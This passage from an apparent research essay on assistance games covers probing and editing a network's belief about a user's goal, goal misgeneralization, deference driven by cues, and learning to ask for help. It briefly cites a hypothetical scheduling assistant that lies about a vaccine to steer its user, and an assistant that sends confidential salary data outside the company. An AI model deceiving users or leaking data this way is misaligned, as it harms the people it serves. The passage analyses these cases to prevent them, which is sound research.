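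Later work edited networks' internal beliefs. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) changed a network's estimate of a hidden cause, and the network's predictions shifted as Bayes' rule requires. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the outputs of two simple machines that reacted to each other. The networks held a separate belief about each machine's hidden memory, which linear probes recovered almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). Replacing the belief about one machine with a belief from another sequence moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions, although this kind of editing worked less well for some pairs of machines.

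Separate beliefs also take fewer dimensions to represent. By the paper's formulas, if each machine has three memory states and one machine has two possible outputs, a network needs 7 dimensions to track the machines separately and up to 17 to track them jointly. This gives some reason to expect that an assistant's belief about its user, if it has one, could be edited without disturbing everything else.

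A user's goal is also a hidden state, so these results make it more plausible that an assistant's network could contain a belief over goals. But these networks only observed sequences and learned from the loss on every symbol, while an assistant has to act and learns from rewards.

Language models also represent facts in editable form. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers changed a model's representation of a beaker from full to empty, and the model then wrote actions that suited an empty beaker. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses probes to estimate what an agent in a grid world believes about its position, a key and a door.

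### What other people believe, and who they are

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested whether a model represents someone else's belief separately from the truth. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, which Noor sees in one version but not in the other. The researchers gave Mistral-7B, a small language model, the story and a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They probed its attention heads, the components that move information between words, for whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

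Many heads revealed what was true in the story. Most revealed nothing about Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers revealed it with over 80% accuracy. The model used this information poorly, correctly answering only 33% of two-option questions about characters with false beliefs. Steering it towards "the character believes this, but it is false" raised that figure to 66%, while steering it in random directions had no effect. Accuracy on characters with true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%, so part of the gain may just reflect a push towards the answer that false-belief questions require. That push cannot explain the whole gain, because the share of stories for which the model got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right rose from 31% to 58%.

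These representations are also unstable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's representation of other people's beliefs shifts even with prompt changes that should not matter, while its representation of the truth stays fairly constant. If an assistant's representation of its user changed with irrelevant wording, its belief about the user would be partly a reaction to cues.

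Other probes have detected facts about the user. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, had language models write thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or social class. Their probes identified these attributes from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B in 94% to 98% of held-out conversations. To test edits to the activations, they asked the model the same question twice with opposite settings, such as a rich user and a poor one. GPT-4 correctly matched the two answers to their settings for 93% to 100% of the questions. In one case, the model offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii until the researchers set the user's class to low, when it claimed that there were no direct flights.

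The probes that read the attributes best were not the best for editing, and edits made with them succeeded only 80% to 93% of the time. A user's age or class may affect what the user probably wants, but a model could track both attributes without representing two possible meanings of a request.

### What the user wants

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studies something closer to a goal, namely whether people who share something they have made want feedback or only acknowledgement. It finds that language models represent this intent more reliably than they act on it. When users wanted acknowledgement, a 3-billion-parameter model gave the right kind of reply 65% of the time, and steering raised this to 98%. However, the steering pushed towards one known intent, so it may have suppressed feedback directly without changing any estimate of what the user wanted.

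Researchers have also found signals of ambiguity inside networks. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) located one in a small number of neurons. In *AmbiSteer* (2026), which used ambiguous questions about images, the model Qwen3-VL asked for clarification 3% of the time with steering alone, 44% with an instruction alone, and 92% with both. Steering combined with an instruction can therefore make a model defer more often. But an ambiguity signal is not a belief over goals, because it does not specify the possible meanings or how likely each one is. A model could also learn it from surface features.

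*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) contains the nearest thing to a belief over θ. In each of five rounds, a language model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user's hidden θ consists of four weights, for departure time, duration, stops and price. Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and the user always prefers the flight with the highest weighted total.

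The researchers compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B. One had learned to copy the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, and the other had learned from users' true choices.

| Measure | Trained on Bayesian recommendations | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian assistant | 84% | 69% |
| Error of the belief that probes read (0 is perfect) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy after edits to the belief (chance is about 50%) | 77% | 52% |

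For comparison, a probe that gave all five values of a weight equal probability would have an error of 0.62 to 0.77, and probes on the original model did little better. In both trained versions, the order of earlier rounds made no significant difference to the belief, as Bayes' rule requires. When some of the user's choices were random, the probes read beliefs that were too confident, but this may be a fault of the probes, which were trained on users who made no random choices.

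To make the edits, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which, for example, the Bayesian assistant was surest that the user disliked high prices. They blended this average into other conversations, across eight layers. The last row of the table shows how well each model then changed its recommendation when the new belief called for a change and kept it otherwise. Random edits of the same size barely affected the answers. In the upper layers, probes could still read the belief, but editing it there had no effect, so the information was present but unused.

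The model trained on Bayesian recommendations therefore has a distribution over what someone else wants and partly acts on it. The experiment could not test deference, because the prompt told the model not to say it needed more information. The model had also learned from an assistant that already had such a belief, much as AssistanceZero's policy learned from a planner that used one.

The other model, trained on users' true choices, is more relevant to assistance games because those choices, like an assistance-game reward, depend on θ and not on anybody's belief about it. By the meta-learning argument, enough training on true choices should also produce Bayesian behaviour, but this model fell short. It also did not use all the information it encoded. When the researchers fed the beliefs read by the probes into an exact calculation of the best flight, agreement with the Bayesian assistant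 rose by 9 percentage points, compared with 2 for the first model. Its poor result after edits may partly reflect the choice of layers to edit, which the researchers had made for the first model.

### What agents learn from reward alone

In an early test, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, studied three agents that had to cover three landmarks without colliding. A linear probe on one agent's activations predicted which landmark another agent would end up at with 50% to 70% accuracy, where chance is 33%. The same probe did worse on the agent's raw observations, so the network had made the information more explicit. But all three agents shared one known objective, so the probe predicted a partner's destination rather than its objective. The researchers also did not edit the activations.

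In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited the activations of a network that controlled a mouse in a maze. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with cheese near the upper right corner, and in new mazes the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of activations that roughly map the maze) tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing these channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the mouse's most likely move at a fork in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often drew the mouse to the matching spot in the maze.

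Training on reward can therefore produce an internal goal representation that researchers can find and edit. But the mouse's goal was its own and the cheese was visible, whereas an assistant would have to represent someone else's goal without ever seeing it.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) examines a hidden property of another agent. The agents it studied had memory, learned from task reward alone, and played Overcooked with partners who differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. At the start of an episode, probes could not read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory, but the probes became more accurate as the two played, even when the agent had never met the partner before.

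The probes were most accurate when the agent could tell its partner which job to do, and much less accurate when it could not. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents model their partners only when doing so helps them make a decision. If that holds for assistants, an assistant whose simulated users always hedge when a request is ambiguous would have little reason to track their goals to decide when to ask. Another possible explanation is that an agent that assigns its partner to the faster job remembers the assignment, and a probe could infer the speeds from that memory. Editing the memory might distinguish these explanations, but the researchers only probed it. The probes also looked for a partner's speed, which is a skill rather than a goal.

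Allchin measured how often reward teaches an agent to track a hidden state. In one task, an agent and a random process build a string of 0s and 1s, each choosing about half the digits, and the agent earns a reward only if the final number of 1s is even. A network of the same type tracked the count perfectly when trained on the right answers, but agents trained only on reward often failed. Among 103 new tasks in which, as in this one, the same digit never takes two different states to the same state, 86 agents did not learn the state.

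Most of those agents also earned little reward, and few agents earned high reward without knowing the state. This is mildly encouraging for assistance games, since it suggests that a successful agent has usually learned what it needed to track. But a string of digits contains no substitute for the count, whereas a hedging user gives an assistant an easy substitute for working out the goal. The digits an agent has seen also fully determine the hidden state, so these agents needed memory but didn't need to estimate probabilities.

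*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) found that training agents to predict as well as to earn reward brought their internal states consistently closer to Bayesian beliefs than training on reward alone. Designers of cooperative agents often add prediction too. For instance, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) trains a separate module to predict a partner's location and next actions. Because such a module is trained to predict, like AssistanceZero's goal head, it can't be used to determine what an agent would learn from reward alone.

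### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have trained an assistant on an assistance-game reward alone, probed it for a belief about the human's goal, and then edited that belief to see whether deference follows. Current methods are good enough to try this in a small game:

1. Give the office four possible recipients, so that a single signal for ambiguity cannot stand in for the whole belief. Each request comes with a few hints, and the assistant can ask or send. Keep the game small enough to calculate the exact Bayesian belief.
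2. Train many copies on the reward, with no prediction loss. For half of them, simulated users hedge almost exactly when a request is ambiguous. For the rest, hedging is unrelated to ambiguity.
3. Train probes to read the four probabilities, and test them on combinations of hints that the probes have not seen. Compare them with probes trained on the raw request and on untrained copies.
4. Leave the request as it is and edit the belief. Compare the results with random edits and with edits to whatever signal the network has for hedging.
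5. Vary the value of asking. An assistant whose belief in one recipient has been set to 80% should ask when asking is worth 0.8 and send the document when asking is worth 0.5.

The last step guards against an edit that simply switches questions on or off. The possible results have different meanings:

| What changes when researchers edit the belief | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both the choice of recipient and the decision to ask | Deference is uncertainty-driven |
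| The choice of recipient, but the assistant still asks exactly when the user hedges | The assistant has a belief about the goal, but its deference is cue-driven |
| Nothing | The assistant does not use the belief, or the edit missed the part of the network that does |

Researchers could easily miss the middle result, because a probe would find an accurate belief and editing that belief would show that the assistant used it to choose recipients. If they stopped there, they might wrongly conclude that the assistant would also ask whenever its belief was split between possible goals.

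## Is the wrong goal more or less likely than with a fixed reward?

No published experiment appears to have trained agents on assistance-game rewards and on fixed rewards in the same environment and counted how often each kind pursues a wrong goal. For now, researchers have to judge from theory and from experiments on related agents whether assistance games make goal misgeneralization more or less likely.

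A fair comparison would need three groups of agents, because an assistance game differs from a game like CoinRun in two ways. The goal changes between episodes, and the agent can't see it.

| Training | Example from the office |
|---|---|
| One goal | Every document goes to accounting |
| A changing goal that the agent sees | Each request names the department |
| A changing goal that the agent does not see | The request says "Sam", and the assistant has to infer which one or ask |

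Laidlaw and colleagues came closest to comparing the last two. They found that assistants trained with PPO could build houses they were shown but barely helped when the house was hidden. However, they measured how much the assistants built, and an assistant that builds nothing gives little evidence about which goal it would pursue.

### What a changing goal rules out

An office assistant trained on one goal could learn to send everything to accounting. If half the users want their documents sent to sales, that policy earns 0 on average, compared with 0.8 for asking, so training strongly selects against it. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents were less likely to learn the wrong goal when the coin's position varied more in training. An assistance game already includes some of this variety because θ changes between episodes.

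Changing the goal during training gives the same protection when the agent can see the goal, so the protection does not come from hiding it. It also covers only the ways in which the training goals differ. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a hypothetical scheduling assistant that has learned to arrange meetings in restaurants. It persuades its user to go to one by lying about how well a vaccine works, and the user falls ill. Training with thousands of simulated users would not prevent this if they all liked restaurants.

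Another advantage of assistance games is that a person is still there after deployment. Nobody corrects a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin, but an assistant that sends a document to the wrong Sam will probably hear about it, and its training may have taught it to respond to corrections. Small errors also do little harm if the assistant still asks when it is very unsure. Suppose it acts whenever it is more than 80% sure, although the right threshold is 90%. It loses the most when it is just over 80% sure, where acting is worth about 0.6 and asking is worth 0.8, so it loses at most 0.2 per request. This argument assumes that the assistant's confidence is accurate and that people can undo its mistakes.

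### Wrong ways to read a person

An agent can still learn a poor way of finding out what to do when its goal changes. In Shah and colleagues' example, no fixed route between the coloured spheres could earn full reward, but the agent learned to follow its partner. Varying the goal further would not have helped as long as the partner was always right.

An assistant has more to learn about its partner than an agent trained on a fixed reward does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that the assistant's belief update depends on the human's entire policy. The assistant also has to learn how common each goal is and when to defer. In learning any of these, it could pick up a habit that works only with the people it trained with.

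| Proxy goal | Why it can earn reward in training | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Do what most users want | Simulated users have similar goals | A user wants something unusual |
| Please the human model | Simulated users are pleased exactly when their goal is met | The user is happy with code that has a hidden bug |
| Ask on cue | Users hedge when their requests are ambiguous | A user states an ambiguous request confidently |
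| Follow the most recent instruction | Users give a new instruction only to correct an old one | The new instruction is a slip, or comes from someone else |

In an assistance game, the training program calculates the reward from θ, so the assistant earns nothing just for pleasing the simulated user. Pleasing the user becomes a proxy only if the user's approval reliably indicates that the assistant has done well according to θ.

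An assistant that always follows the most recent instruction is harder to recognize as faulty, because it accepts every correction. Suppose a user says that salary data must stay within the company, and an hour later asks the assistant to send the salary file to a mailing list that includes an outside consultant. This assistant would send the file, although treating both instructions as evidence about what the user wants should lead it to ask first.

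The most worrying proxies affect deference, because people rely on deference to catch the assistant's other mistakes. An assistant that asks only when users hedge makes all its mistakes on requests it did not ask about. Operators have less reason to expect an agent with a fixed reward to ask, so they may supervise it more carefully in other ways.

Hiding the goal also makes the reward noisier. An agent that can see which Sam the user means loses 2 every time it picks the wrong one (it earns −1 instead of 1). An assistant that has to guess earns 1 or −1 with equal probability, so it needs about 6 guesses to estimate their average value with a standard error of 0.4, half the difference in value between guessing and asking. If the human's own successes and mistakes also affect the shared reward, with a standard deviation of 5, the same precision takes about 163 guesses. When only 1% of requests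 are both ambiguous and plainly worded, collecting that many guesses takes about 16,000 episodes instead of about 600.

An early habit may also slow later learning, as it did when Brown and Young's agents moved on to a second goal. If assistants learn the same way, one that has learned to ask whenever users hedge might learn little about checking the address book as long as hedging and ambiguity nearly always occur together. This is a guess, because Brown and Young's agents only navigated mazes.

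### How rare must the distinguishing episodes be?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that follows a proxy can count as nearly optimal if the share of training situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, α, is no greater than ε, the amount by which training may fall short of the best return. For deference, an episode is distinguishing if the cue doesn't match the real uncertainty, because the user either hedges about a clear request or states an ambiguous one plainly.

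The theorem assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. Its argument still works for single requests if we define a "level" as the request the assistant sees, with the user's meaning drawn at random. The loss in a level is then an average over the possible meanings.

Rewards for ordinary documents range from −1 to 1, so a shortfall of 1% of that range is 0.02 per request. For each kind of distinguishing episode, the table gives the largest share of training it could make up before the habit's average loss exceeded a given tolerance, assuming no other kind of distinguishing episode occurred. This share is the tolerance divided by the loss per episode.

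| Episode | What the habit loses | Largest share, tolerance 0.02 | Largest share, tolerance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear request, hedged wording | 0.2 | 10% | 50% |
| Ambiguous request, plain wording | 0.8 | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| The same, with a confidential document | 4.8 | 0.4% | 2.1% |

The last row uses the earlier penalty of 9 for sending a confidential document to the wrong person. With that penalty, guessing is worth −4 on average and asking is worth 0.8.

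Training removes high-loss guesses most easily and needless questions least easily, which is the order people would want. But situations where a guess loses a lot may be rare. If 1% of training requests involve a confidential document, and 1% of those are ambiguous and in plain wording, the habit loses only 0.0005 per request on average from these. Training could easily leave it in place, and it would still lose 4.8 each time such a request came up after deployment.

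A habit that could survive according to these figures may still disappear. The search habit that Yang and colleagues studied barely reduced the reward, so by this calculation it could have survived at any share. But it disappeared once the cue became unreliable enough, so something other than the final reward must have influenced which habit the model learned.

### Measuring regret when the goal is hidden

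Regret-based training looks for the situations in which an agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In an assistance game, the result depends on whether "best possible" means the best that an assistant could do if it saw θ, or the best it could do without seeing θ. For the assistant that reacts to hedging, the two give different answers:

| Request | What the assistant does | Regret if the benchmark sees θ | Regret if it does not |
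|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, plain wording | Acts | 0 | 0 |
| Clear, hedged wording | Asks | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ambiguous, hedged wording | Asks | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ambiguous, plain wording | Guesses | 1 | 0.8 |

With either benchmark, an adversary that maximizes regret starts with ambiguous requests in plain wording, and the assistant learns to ask about them. If the benchmark has access to θ, every ambiguous request still has a regret of 0.2 that no training can remove. Needless questions about clear requests have the same regret, so the adversary has no particular reason to choose the requests that prompt them, and the assistant may go on asking them. This is the weaker guarantee from the appendix of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, with an irreducible gap of 0.2. If the benchmark, like the assistant, has no access to θ, only the needless questions still have regret, so the adversary turns next to the requests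 that prompt them.

The benchmark also has to average over a request's possible meanings. In any single episode where the user means accounting, an assistant that always sends documents to accounting looks perfect, even though it can't see θ. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this problem in repeated games by making the benchmark assistant's response depend only on the human's action.

Estimating regret from the agent's highest past return has the same weakness. After one lucky guess, the highest return is 1, so asking seems to have a regret of 0.2 from then on. The training program could avoid this by replaying each request with a newly drawn meaning and comparing average returns.

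An adversary that chooses the user's meaning as well as the wording can also teach the assistant to ignore what it knows about its users. Suppose 95% of documents for "Sam" go to the Sam in accounting, so choosing accounting without asking is worth 0.9 on average, while asking is worth 0.8. The adversary can make the user mean the Sam in sales every time the assistant chooses accounting without asking. The assistant then learns to ask every time, which is a fairly safe mistake.

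The adversary has to control the human model to find the distinguishing episodes. If simulated users hedge in every ambiguous request and never otherwise, changing the document or recipient cannot produce an episode with hedging but no ambiguity, or the reverse. But an adversary with complete freedom could invent users who say "accounting" and mean sales. Designers therefore have to decide which users are realistic, and the guarantee covers only those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran their main experiments in mazes where the agent could see its goal, so their results do not show how well the method works when the goal is hidden.

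### Does learning to ask for help avoid the problem?

Even if no training episode distinguishes the intended goal from the wrong one, an agent might still ask for help in unfamiliar situations after deployment. In 1,000 CoinRun runs with the coin in random places, Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask an expert agent, trained on such levels, to choose its next action.

One group of methods made the agent ask when it was unsure which action to take, but it mostly asked too late, at the far wall. Another method, which used an anomaly detector to look for unusual observations, did slightly better using the game's images and better still using the agent's internal features.

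Asking for help at random moments did significantly better than asking when the agent was unsure, and about as well as the anomaly detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests brought help earlier, before the agent had made its mistake.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two policies for asking, directly on levels with misplaced coins, to see how well they could do. Both did far better than all the other methods. One policy received the game's images and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the original agent's internal features and asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were.

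This is an example of cue-driven deference. The original agent's features apparently contained no sign of the coin, so the policy that relied on them used ledges as a substitute. This worked very well in those levels but would presumably fail where coins were never near ledges.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 19 environments, 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. They also trained policies directly in the test conditions, and in 15 environments these did better when they could see the environment than when they had only the agent's internal information. They suggest that an agent trained only to act alone does not develop easily usable information about its own uncertainty.

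An assistance game might make the wrong goal less likely than a fixed reward would, because uncertainty about the goal affects the assistant's reward from the start. But if hedging almost perfectly predicts ambiguity during training, the assistant is under little more pressure to represent the possible goals than the CoinRun agent was to represent the coin.

Training a language model to ask good questions has produced more encouraging results. In their later work on HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B by rewarding it 0.3 for each question about a deliberate gap in its instructions and penalizing it 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also received a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in software tasks, and vice versa. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to detect uncertainty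 they could not resolve themselves, rather than learning rules specific to one kind of task.

The transfer is evidence against a rule that works only for databases, but a cue that occurs in both kinds of task would also transfer. For example, a model could learn to ask about vague words, such as "quick" in the database request about pit stops or "appropriately" in the software request about version numbers. To check, researchers could define "quick" somewhere in the database and see whether the model looks it up or asks anyway. The reward also differs from an assistance game's because the model receives it directly for finding gaps that the annotators had created.

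People may even prefer an agent that reacts to cues. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a policy that learned when an exploring robot should ask for help. The policy outperformed fixed thresholds in simulation, and in a user study it improved exploration and reduced the supervisors' workload. Yet participants trusted alerts based on fixed thresholds slightly more, probably because they came at obvious moments, such as when the robot stopped. The study covered only one task and environment, but it suggests that training an assistant on users' approval could favour predictable cues over better judgement.

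Designers could also hand-write the rule for when the agent asks for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in general, an agent that can make irreparable mistakes must either keep asking a mentor or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also found an algorithm that avoids both outcomes when the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to agents that also have to earn a high reward. Their agent asks when its situation is too unlike those it has seen. Over time, its average performance approaches the mentor's, and it asks less often.

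The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on total regret after T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Reducing the bound on average regret tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps when n is 1, and ten billion times as many when n is 4.

The proof also assumes that the agent has a measure of how similar two situations are, and that what it learned in one carries over to others close to it. With a good measure, the agent asks questions for the right reason. But if the office assistant's measure compares only the wording of requests and ignores the address book, which lists two Sams, a plainly worded request to send a document to Sam looks like thousands of clear requests it has already handled. The assistant then sends the document without asking which Sam the user means.
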